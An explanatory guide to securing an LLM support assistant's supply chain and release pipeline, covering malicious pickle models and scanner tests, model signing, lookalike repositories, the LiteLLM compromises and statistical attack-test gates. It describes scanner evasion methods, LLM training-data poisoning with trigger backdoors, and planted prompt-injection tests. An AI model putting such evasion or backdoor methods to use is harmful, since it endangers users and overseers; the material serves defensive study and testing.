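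MalHug analysed 705,991 models and identified 91 as malicious, 76 of which used pickle or a closely related format. Some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations. Ten came from one account, whose owner had labelled them as research and warned people not to download them, but they still connected to outside servers when loaded.

MalHug avoided many false alarms by tracing the data. It found `getattr` 3,775 times in model files, and none of these uses was malicious. The count of 91 malicious models may be too low, because the researchers had no set of correctly labelled models to measure how many MalHug missed.

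### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that these 91 were the only malicious models and that a scanner caught 95% of malicious models while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Its results on the whole collection would be:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 86 | 7,059 | 7,145 |
| No alarm | 5 | 698,841 | 698,846 |
| Total | 91 | 705,900 | 705,991 |

Only 86 of the 7,145 alarms would be real, or 1.2%. Leaving out the 133,058 repositories that contained no model raises this to only 1.5%. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then:

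share of alarms that are real = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is about 0.00013, or one model in 7,758. Because *p* is so small, the result depends mostly on *f*. Catching every malicious model would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 1.3%. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag at most about one harmless model in 8,200.

A hub that automatically blocked every flagged model would remove about 82 harmless ones for each malicious one. Checking the alarms by hand first, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,200 hours. This may be why Hugging Face shows warnings and leaves the decision to the user.

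An automatic block makes more sense for the kettle company. If the engineer scans five harmless candidates for the support assistant, the scanner has about a 5% chance of flagging at least one, and the engineer can easily choose another model. A flag is probably a false alarm, but it raises the chance that the model is malicious from one in 7,758 to about one in 83.

### What tests of the scanners found

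Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools on 3,000 harmless models and 3,000 malicious ones. They made the malicious models by adding code to 1,000 ordinary models in each of three ways. The added code called a function from a little-known Python package, a function in a separate file supplied with the model, or a tampered version of a module that allowlists permit.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged |
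|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Static, both kinds of list | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Static, denylist | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Static, allowlist | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic | 2,681 | 0 |

The tampered module was the most effective attack. Five tools each scanned 1,000 models that used it, and they missed it in 63% of the 5,000 checks. Fickling caught all 1,000 models and ModelTracer caught 821, so most of the misses came from the other three tools. Fickling's result is of little use, though, because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models.

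The researchers also uploaded a few examples to four model hubs. The tampered-module attack got past all five of Hugging Face's scanners, while PickleScan marked the other two attacks as suspicious. The other three hubs did not scan the uploads. The tampered-module attack works only if the victim first installs the module. Pradhan and colleagues found that only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories had a file listing packages to install, so a careful engineer should find a request to install a package unusual.

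SafePickle's published results overstate its lead over other scanners. Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and report an F1 score of 90%, against 63% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. SafePickle's figure appears to be an average of separate scores for malicious and harmless files, while the other scanners' figures cover malicious files only. Calculated for malicious files only, SafePickle's score would be about 82%, assuming the researchers tested it on a fifth of the files.

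SafePickle's lead over the other scanners disappeared on unfamiliar data. On the models from the PickleBall study, it caught 93% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan did better on both counts.

DITTO has the strongest results so far. Qin and colleagues tested it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It caught all 92 and flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.9% for ModelScan. It took about four seconds per file, while the older scanners took about a fifth of a second. If DITTO performed equally well on MalHug's collection, it would still raise about 4,900 false alarms, and only 1.8% of its alarms would be real.

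DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model inside it. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, although these were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also attempt prompt injection by writing text in the pickle to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted the one example the researchers describe, but they call this test preliminary.

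The results for PickleScan vary so much from one study to the next that they could belong to different programs:

| Test set | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Models from the PickleBall study, tested by Ohayon and colleagues | 97% | 7% |
| Qin and colleagues | 100% of those it could read | 29% |
| Ohayon and colleagues' own files | 97% | 100% |

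Part of the explanation is how the researchers chose their files. Pradhan and colleagues counted a model as harmless only if Hugging Face's scanners, including its version of PickleScan, had not flagged it, which almost guaranteed a low rate of false alarms. The studies may also have differed on whether to count PickleScan's "suspicious" label as an alarm. A vendor's accuracy figure means little without a description of the test set.

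### Four weaknesses that attackers can use

The simplest weakness is a gap in the denylist. Pradhan and colleagues ran their tools on 57 files from an earlier study that misused functions in ordinary libraries. ModelScan caught none and PickleScan caught seven. The two tools with strict allowlists, Fickling and the weights-only loader, caught all 57.

A scanner may also read a file differently from the program that loads it. The nullifAI models described earlier used a type of compression that PickleScan did not expect. In 2025 the security firm JFrog reported three more flaws in PickleScan, which version 0.0.31 fixed. PickleScan relied on a file's extension to decide how to read it, and it failed to scan archives with a wrong checksum, even though PyTorch would still load them. The third flaw was another gap in the denylist, which missed functions in submodules of forbidden modules.

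Qin and colleagues included seven files with unusual packaging in their test, and none of the three older scanners could read them. The published miss rates exclude files that a scanner could not read. ModelScan's published rate is 8.4%, but if unreadable files are counted, it apparently failed to catch 16 of the 92 malicious models, or 17%. Engineers should therefore treat a failed scan as a warning that the file may be malicious.

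In other attacks, the name that the scanner reads does not show which code will run. The tampered module is one example, since its name is on the approved list. Qin and colleagues found another, in which a pickle refers to a function by its number in a table and changes that table while the file loads. ModelScan read and passed both of their test files. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it did not recognise one of the imports.

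Malicious code can also stay inactive during a scan. Pradhan and colleagues made a version of the tampered-module attack that does nothing on a virtual machine. Fickling flagged it, but the other nine scanners they tried, including ModelTracer, did not.

### Whether the test files resemble real malware

Real malicious models have mostly been much cruder than these. When Pradhan and colleagues ran the scanners on 85 of the malicious files that MalHug had found, PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84. Neither had caught any of the 3,000 models the researchers made.

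Neither result is a good estimate of how well a scanner protects the kettle company. MalHug used ModelScan and Fickling to pick out suspicious files, so a model that evaded both would probably never have entered the collection. The 3,000 new models are also less varied than they might seem, because the researchers used only 20 pieces of malicious code for each type of attack and copied them into many models.

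DITTO's test has a similar limitation. Of its 92 malicious models, 83 apparently came from the PickleBall study, which took nearly all of its samples from models that existing scanners had flagged. Qin and colleagues also removed one model from that collection because it turned out to be harmless, so even carefully chosen labels can contain errors.

The scanners probably catch most attackers who reuse well-known code. They offer much less protection against someone who keeps changing a file until it passes the free scanners. A clean result therefore doesn't justify loading a pickle without the weights-only loader.

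### Backdoors in the weights

None of these scanners can detect harmful behaviour that a model learned in training. If someone trained the support assistant's model to approve every refund when a message contains a certain phrase, that backdoor would exist only in the values of the weights, and the file would contain no suspicious function, whatever its format.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by poisoning its training data. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish,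 so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever it read the phrase.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size tested, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably. Its success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

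Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to leak customer data or approve refunds, or that the number stays the same for much larger models. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. That may be easier if the kettle company later fine-tunes its model on customers' conversations, because a customer can write as many messages as they like. In the researchers' fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

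*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers developed to look for such backdoors without knowing the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tries these fragments as possible triggers and checks whether they cause unusual patterns in the model's internal activity and output. In their tests, the researchers recovered working triggers from several kinds of poisoned model.

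The method needs the weights, so the kettle company could use it on a downloaded model but not on one it accesses through a vendor's API. It works best when the trigger always produces nearly the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code that differs each time is harder to find. The researchers tested the method on backdoors planted for research. An attacker who knew the method might train a model to avoid the patterns it detects.

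## Verifying who made a model and that nobody has changed it

A scanner examines a file's contents but can't establish where the file came from. The kettle company's engineer has recorded a hash of each downloaded file, which reveals later changes but not whether somebody replaced the files on the hub before the download. To rule that out, the engineer needs the publisher's digital signature, which an attacker can't forge.

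### Hashes and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. Two people can therefore check that they have the same 100-gigabyte model by comparing hashes.

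A hash on the model's web page is weak protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys, a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that the publisher gives to everyone. The publisher calculates the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. Without the private key, an attacker cannot produce a valid signature for a replacement file.

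According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's NIM software automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but users have to verify the signature in a separate step.

### Signing a model that consists of many files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a free library for signing models in any format. HiddenLayer, which helped develop it with Google and NVIDIA, dates version 1.0 to early April 2025. In June of that year the project published its signature format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

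1. The publisher's program hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the chat template.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

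*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises publishers against signing each file separately. An attacker could, for example, combine the latest weights with a faulty chat template from an older release, and each file would still have a valid signature. A single signed manifest ties together the files of one release.

The check can also detect added files. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to make sure, before they verify, that nobody has added, removed or modified a file. A Python file added to the repository should therefore make the check fail, unless it is in a folder that the command skips. IBM's command skips the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its records.

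An engineer who downloads only the safetensors files, not the pickle files, can still check them because each file has its own hash. CoSAI recommends verifying the files straight after the download and again just before loading, since someone could change them in between.

Any change to the weights, even a harmless one such as converting them to GGUF, requires a new signature. If a stranger converted them, the engineer can verify at most the stranger's signature.

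### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS works with several kinds of signature, which differ in whom the user has to trust. If the publisher signs with a bare key, the user needs a safe way to learn whose key it is. A certificate links a public key to a name, and an authority that the user already trusts can vouch for the link. A publisher can also issue its own certificate, but the user then has to get it from a safe source, as with a bare key.

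According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the company's certificate from its model catalogue, NGC. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace the models, the signatures and the certificate together. Users would be safer if they downloaded the certificate once, checked it through another channel and kept a copy.

With either method, the publisher may have to guard a private key for years. CoSAI warns that attackers could use a leaked key to sign malicious files. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models. The publisher's training program proves its identity through a login provider. Sigstore then issues that identity a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. The log entry lets users verify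 the model long after the certificate has expired, and the publisher can watch the log for signatures it did not make.

| Method | What the user needs beforehand | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's own key | The public key | The source of the key, and the publisher's care in guarding the private key |
| A certificate from an authority | The authority's own certificate | The authority's identity checks, and the publisher's care in guarding the private key |
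| Sigstore | The account the publisher signs with, and its login provider | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and log, and the security of the publisher's account |

Google recommends Sigstore as the default, mainly because most developers don't want to manage keys. That is a good reason, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still obtain a valid certificate. The attacker's signature would appear in Sigstore's log, which helps only if somebody monitors the log.

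### Recording what a model was made from

A publisher can also sign statements about how it made the model. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and other properties, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework that includes a standard form for provenance records. A bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a product, which for AI includes the datasets, earlier models and software. In the GitHub discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials can all use the same underlying format. A company could therefore check all three with much the same tools.

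Suppose the kettle company fine-tunes the support assistant on old conversations. It saves the result as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works together with the unchanged base model. A short bill of materials might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | The model's publisher | The support department | The company's training program |
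| Version | The commit the engineer approved | Export of 1 September 2026 | Version 3 |
| Hash | 7c09… | b2d4… | e81f… |
| Made from | Training data the publisher has not disclosed | 12,000 conversations with names removed | Base model 7c09… and data b2d4… |
| Signed by | The publisher | The company | The company |

If the company later learns that a customer planted harmful examples in those conversations, it can look up b2d4… and find every adapter that used them. The base model's files have not changed, so the publisher's signature on them is still valid.

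The entry for the base model's training data is the weakest part. The company can't fill it in for most open-weight models because the publishers don't disclose the data, and checking a signature doesn't reveal it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed exactly these files. It does not prove that the model is harmless, accurate or well trained, as CoSAI acknowledges. Three attacks on the support assistant show why this limit matters.

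Suppose an attacker breaks into the publisher's hub account and replaces the chat template with one that instructs the model to approve every refund. Verification fails because the template no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also changes the manifest, verification still fails because the signature no longer matches. The attacker could instead delete the signature and hope the engineer assumes the model was never signed. The company should therefore reject an unsigned release from a publisher that normally signs.

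This works only if the publisher signs the model before uploading it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle in which the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. This is convenient for publishers, but users have to trust the hub again. An attacker who had taken over the publisher's account there could also get a valid signature by uploading an altered model. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model, but that isn't true of this design.

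An engineer might download a model from an account whose name resembles the real publisher's. The impostor can sign the model with their own account, and the signature will be valid. To verify a Sigstore signature, the engineer has to enter the identity that should have signed the model. The check will reject the model if the engineer takes that identity from the real publisher's website, but not if they copy it from the impostor's instructions.

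Even the correct name can lead to the wrong model. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker can register an abandoned publisher name on a hub and recreate the old path to a model. Software that downloads models by name alone would then fetch the attacker's version. Checking the model's signature helps, because the new owner of the name does not have the old owner's key or login.

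**A malicious model with a correct signature.** If the publisher is dishonest, or somebody planted a backdoor during training, before the publisher signed the model, the hashes still match and the identity is still the expected one. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, but this cannot help if the training was compromised. The account behind the AI-built repository described earlier could also have signed its files correctly.

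After such an attack, the signature may still help the company identify the signer, stop accepting that signer's models and find every server that has the same files. To catch the malicious model beforehand, the company has to rely on scanning, testing and limits on what the assistant can do.

### How common lookalike names are

In 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded. They identified 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes, of which 10.4% had suspicious or harmful characteristics. That is about 164 models, or one in 6,200 of those checked. They also examined 127,011 organisations and found 302 with lookalike names, of which 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent. Companies may well use models outside the top 100, and the model count excludes imitations of those.

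Most of the lookalikes showed no sign of harm, partly because people who fine-tune a model often keep its name and add a few characters. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) concludes that detectors designed for ordinary software packages will therefore miss some lookalike models.

The publisher's name may be a better clue. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `facebook-llama`, an account offering a Llama 2 model under the same name as the one from Meta's real account, `meta-llama`. The paper's detector flagged it as a threat, which does not mean that the model contained malware. The detector compares names, then filters out harmless packages using other information, such as their descriptions and maintainers. This filtering reduced false positives from 77% to 13%. In the detector's first three months at a security company, analysts confirmed that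 301 of the packages it flagged were attacks, but this total is not limited to AI models.

An imitation may be harmless when it first appears. Jiang and colleagues studied 240 malicious packages on NPM, a registry for JavaScript software, and found that 32 of them (13.3%) received their malware at least five days after release. This is another reason to stay with one approved revision.

Popularity is also a poor guide to who made a model. According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, most of the fake OpenAI repository's 667 likes came from automated accounts.

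Hugging Face lets an organisation verify its identity by showing that it controls a web domain. Verification can help an engineer tell `meta-llama` from an imitation, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counted only 199 verified organisations out of 6,243, or about 3%. The share may have changed since then.

### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025 and calls itself the first major hub to offer this. One example on its page is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. A valid signature from NVIDIA shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but the engineer still has to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right model from Meta.

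IBM says it signs all the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face. Users verify them through Sigstore and IBM's login service, though IBM still describes the feature as experimental. Google has a signing prototype on Kaggle. Hugging Face does not appear to have announced automatic signing.

Hugging Face has offered a more limited kind of signature, in which people sign their changes to a repository with Git. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site did not publish users' public keys, so outsiders could not check these signatures themselves and had to rely on the site's label.

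A model's signature protects only the users who check it, and NVIDIA's and IBM's instructions both require users to install a separate tool and run a command to do so. Nobody appears to have published how many users verify model signatures.

Nobody seems to have measured whether signing prevents incidents, either. OpenSSF says that signing on Kaggle "dramatically improves trust" but gives no figures, and the announcements from Google, Sigstore and NVIDIA don't mention a signature check catching a tampered model. Signing should stop swapped files, because the cryptography is well understood, but nobody seems to know how often attackers swap files on a hub. In the malicious repositories described earlier, the attackers used their own accounts, so they didn't need to tamper with anyone else's files.

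The kettle company can get some of the benefit of signing even if the publisher doesn't sign its models. Once the engineer has approved a set of files, the company can sign them with its own key and set up the support assistant's server to load only files with that signature. The key should be on a different machine, so that an attacker who breaks into the server cannot sign a replacement. The company's signature would ensure that the server runs the version the engineer checked, but it would not show who made the model.

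## Building security checks into the release pipeline

The kettle company has now checked and signed its model files. The support assistant also includes program code, prompts, company documents and dozens of software packages, and somebody will change one of them almost every week. Nobody can check every change by hand for long, so LLMSecOps puts the checks into the release pipeline, where most of them run automatically.

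### OWASP's nine stages

OWASP's guides to security products divide the life of an LLM application into nine stages. *AI Security Solutions for LLM & GenAI Apps*, a summary of this framework by the consultancy Elevate, lists security tasks for each stage. The table shows some of these tasks and the evidence the kettle company could keep. Elevate describes the release and deployment tasks together, so the division between those two rows is approximate.

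| Stage | Check | Evidence for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and plan | Model the threats and review outside suppliers | A dated list of threats, with a person responsible for each |
| Augment and fine-tune data | Validate data sources and secure the document search | A list of document sources and of who can add text to each |
| Develop and experiment | Review code and check software packages | The reviewer's name on each change, and a list of packages with versions |
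| Test and evaluate | Attack the application and test for unfair treatment | The attacks used, the number of attempts and successes, and the transcripts |
| Release | Validate the pipeline, sign the release and list its components | A signature and a bill of materials |
| Deploy | Check settings, network access and stored passwords | The approved settings, compared with those on the server |
| Operate | Run guardrails and respond to incidents | A log of blocked requests and a record of each incident |
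| Monitor | Look for unusual behaviour and drift | Alerts, with a note of who investigated them |
| Govern | Audit compliance and the access rights of people and machines | A dated audit and a list of every exception granted |

A change does not have to pass through all nine stages. If someone rewrites the returns policy, the company needs to review, test and deploy the new text, but it can keep its threat model.

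### What carries over from ordinary software

Dependency scanning compares an application's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities and malicious releases. It works as well for the support assistant as for any web shop, because PyTorch and Transformers are ordinary packages whose flaws appear in the same databases. Using fewer packages also helps. In May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the package.

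Secret management means keeping passwords and access keys out of code and prompts, giving each program only the ones it needs, and replacing any that leak. The method is the same for an LLM application, but secrets can leak in more places. For example, in March 2026 LiteLLM found that its records of guardrail results could include customers' API keys in plain text.

Code review and least privilege for build machines are also established practices. In code review, a second person reads each change before it goes in. Least privilege means that a machine has only the access its job requires. The machine that runs the tests, for instance, should not hold the key used to publish the release. RAND recommends least privilege for model repositories and training environments too.

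### How attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM

Attackers got malicious code into releases of LiteLLM twice in 2026, which shows what can happen when these ordinary practices fail. LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets an application use models from many vendors through one interface. The security firm Socket puts its downloads at about 23 million a week.

On 24 March somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker apparently bypassed the release pipeline and uploaded them directly. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its pipeline that attackers had compromised earlier. According to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the pipeline ran Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version, which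 exposed the token for publishing to PyPI to the compromised scanner.

In the October attack, the malicious version came out of LiteLLM's own pipeline. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis. On 27 May somebody put a configuration file in a public repository, exposing the master key to an experimental agent platform. The team flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key.

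On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the platform, which held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token gave access to every repository. The attacker then ran build jobs that stole tokens from two more engineers. On 21 October the attacker released version 1.107.0, which stole credentials from the computers that installed it.

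LiteLLM had tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes most of the new controls and how the attacker got past them:

| Control | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| GitHub blocked unapproved changes to the main code | The attacker switched this off with the owner's token and changed the release process to use a lookalike repository |
| Only an account tied to one office laptop could publish | The team had relaxed this rule that week so that two engineers could release fixes every day |
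| One engineer had to approve another's release | The attacker had tokens for both |
| The pipeline signed each release | It signed the malicious one too |
| The pipeline kept a record of each run | The attacker deleted the records through a third account |

The security controls that the attacker had to defeat at LiteLLM were hardly independent, although LiteLLM initially described them as "multiple independent security controls". They relied largely on GitHub accounts, and one owner's token helped the attacker obtain the others.

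The malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The cloud security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Many were probably automated builds, so the number of affected organisations is unknown. The malicious code was in Python's startup files, so it ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM.

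If the kettle company had used LiteLLM, a dependency scanner would probably have missed both attacks at first because nobody had reported them yet. A rule against installing any package version less than a week old would have avoided both, since PyPI withdrew the malicious versions within hours. The rule also delays security fixes, so it needs an exception for urgent ones.

The company should also identify each package by its hash, as it does with the model files. In October, general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to a malicious software image for about two and a half hours.

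### What has to change for a language model

An ordinary software test that passes today should pass tomorrow unless something has changed. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the support assistant may refuse a fraudulent refund nine times and grant it the tenth. Because a single pass is weak evidence, the company has to repeat each test and set a limit on the failure rate.

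Prompts and policy documents need the same treatment as code, since they also shape the assistant's behaviour. The company should keep them under version control, have a second person review each change, and rerun the attack tests afterwards.

A company that uses a hosted model also has to allow for the vendor changing the model between two releases of the application. It can request a fixed version if the vendor offers one, and it should repeat the tests after release. The kettle company avoids this problem by running its own copy of the weights.

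The software around a model can also change an application's behaviour without affecting its answers. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM stopped Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, from reusing earlier work properly when it ran through Amazon's Bedrock service. The answers were still correct, but LiteLLM says daily spending rose two- to threefold for the teams that reported the problem. Release tests should therefore record costs and tool calls as well as replies.

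### How automated attack tests work

In an automated attack test, one program sends attack prompts to the application, a judge marks whether each attack succeeded, and the pipeline blocks the release if too many did.

Three open-source tools approach security checks differently. Garak, from NVIDIA, includes a large collection of prepared attacks and a detector for each kind of failure. PyRIT, from Microsoft, can use a second language model as the attacker, which adjusts its next message after each reply. With promptfoo, developers write test inputs and the conditions that the output must meet, and the tool can fail a pipeline step when too few tests pass.

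Testing only the model with such a tool would miss much of what can go wrong with the support assistant. The test copy should include the document search, the order lookup and a fake refund service that records requests without paying them. The company can then plant instructions to request a refund in a test document, ask an ordinary question about kettles and check whether the model requests one.

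DZone recommends running malicious-prompt tests on every build and every model update. This may be slow with thousands of attempts, since 1,000 attempts at five seconds each take about 83 minutes when run one after another. The company could run a short set of tests on each change and the full set before release.

### How often the judge is wrong

The judge may be a simple text search, a trained classifier or another language model. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared six judges with the majority opinion of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses:

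| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers wrongly marked as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for typical refusal phrases | 56% | 9% | 64% |
| Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta | 72% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91% | 5% | 12% |

The other two judges agreed with the experts 78% and 88% of the time. All the judges date from 2024, and newer models may do better. The test covered jailbreaks, so the rates could be quite different for refunds.

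Even a judge that is right 90% of the time causes trouble in a pipeline. If all 300 attacks on the support assistant fail, the judge will still mark about 30 of them as successes, and a rule that blocks a release for any success would stop practically every release. An engineer can read those 30 transcripts in an afternoon, but successful attacks that the judge misses are harder to find because they are among the hundreds of results that nobody reads.

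The company can run the most important tests without a language model as judge. The fake refund service records whether the model requested a refund and for how much. The company can also put invented customers in the test database and search replies for their addresses. An exact search would miss an address that the model translated or split up, so a person or a second judge should also read a sample of the replies.

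### What a clean test proves

Suppose the company makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The true rate may be far lower, but if it were 1%, a clean result like this one would still occur about once in 20 tests. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

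If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The next table extends the calculation to other test sizes.

| Attempts in the test, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
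| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be reasonably sure that an attacker with 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the company would need to run nearly 6,000 test attacks without a single success. Limiting the damage from each successful attack, as the caps on refunds already do, may be cheaper.

Judges' errors weaken the result further. If a judge misses 61% of successes, as Llama Guard did in *JailbreakBench*, 300 attempts with no reported success are compatible with a true success rate of about 2.5%.

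### When attempts are not independent

These figures assume that each attempt provides new information, which is rarely true of attack tests. Tools often produce many prompts by varying a few templates, and engineers repeat prompts because the model's answers vary.

Take a test that sends ten attack texts 30 times each. If each text either always works or never does, the 29 repeats add nothing. The company has really made ten attempts, and the highest plausible rate is 26% instead of 1%. In practice the answer lies somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such cases:

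effective attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of repeats per text, and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts give as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate is 3.8%. The company has to guess *ρ* because it can't be estimated from a test in which no attack succeeds. Writing more kinds of attack is usually a better use of time than repeating the old ones.

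The attacker's chances also depend on whether attempts are independent. If 1% of texts always work and the rest never do, someone who sends the same text 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. Real attackers change their approach after a refusal, so their chance may be well above the 63% that 100 independent attempts would give. They can also practise in private on the same open-weight model. Once a working text appears on a forum, the next customer may need only one attempt.

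The 1% figure applies only to attacks like the ones the company tried, and no calculation can correct for attacks missing from the test. Publishers may have trained a model to resist well-known public attacks, in which case it will do better on garak's collection than against a determined customer.

### Release gates for the support assistant

A release gate is a check that a version must pass before the pipeline continues. The numbers below are suggestions for the kettle company, and a real company should set its own.

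| Gate | What fails it | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | A package has no recorded hash, has a known serious flaw or is less than a week old | The security lead, for an urgent fix or a flaw that does not affect the assistant |
| Model files | A file lacks the company's own signature | Nobody |
| Secrets | A scan finds a password or access key in code, prompts or settings | Nobody; the company revokes the key before continuing |
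| Review | No second person has approved a change to code, prompts or policy documents | Nobody |
| Hard limits | In tests, a refund above 100 euros, a 21st automatic refund in a day or a lookup of another customer's order goes through | Nobody |
| Attack test | More than two of 1,000 varied attempts produce a refund request that the rules do not allow | The security lead and the head of support together, for at most 14 days and with automatic refunds switched off |
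| Normal service | The assistant wrongly refuses more than 5% of valid refund requests | The head of support |
| Final approval | The build does not come from the company's own protected repository, or the same person starts and approves it | Nobody |

The gate for normal service is there because an assistant that refuses everybody would do very well in the attack test.

The attack test allows up to two successes in 1,000 attempts because a stricter rule would block many good versions. If the rule were no successes in 300 attempts, a version with a true attack success rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. With at most two successes in 1,000, it would fail 8% of the time, while a version with a true rate of 1% would pass about 0.3% of the time. These percentages again assume independent attempts.

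An engineer in a hurry could rerun a failed test. A version with a true rate of 0.5% has a 12% chance of passing a single run, but a 48% chance of passing at least one of five. The company should therefore add up the results of all runs on the same version.

A fixed limit is better than a rule that each version must do no worse than the previous one. If both versions had a true rate of 2%, the new one would score worse by chance about 44% of the time in tests of 300 attempts each.

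LiteLLM's experience suggests that changing a gate should require at least as much approval as overriding it, and that any loosening of a gate should expire automatically. The two people who approve a release should confirm it with physical security keys, so that a stolen token isn't enough to approve one. The pipeline should also send its records to a system where engineers can't delete them.

### Whether such pipelines reduce incidents

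No published study appears to compare incident rates at companies with and without these pipelines. Such a comparison would be difficult because companies that test more probably also detect and record more incidents.
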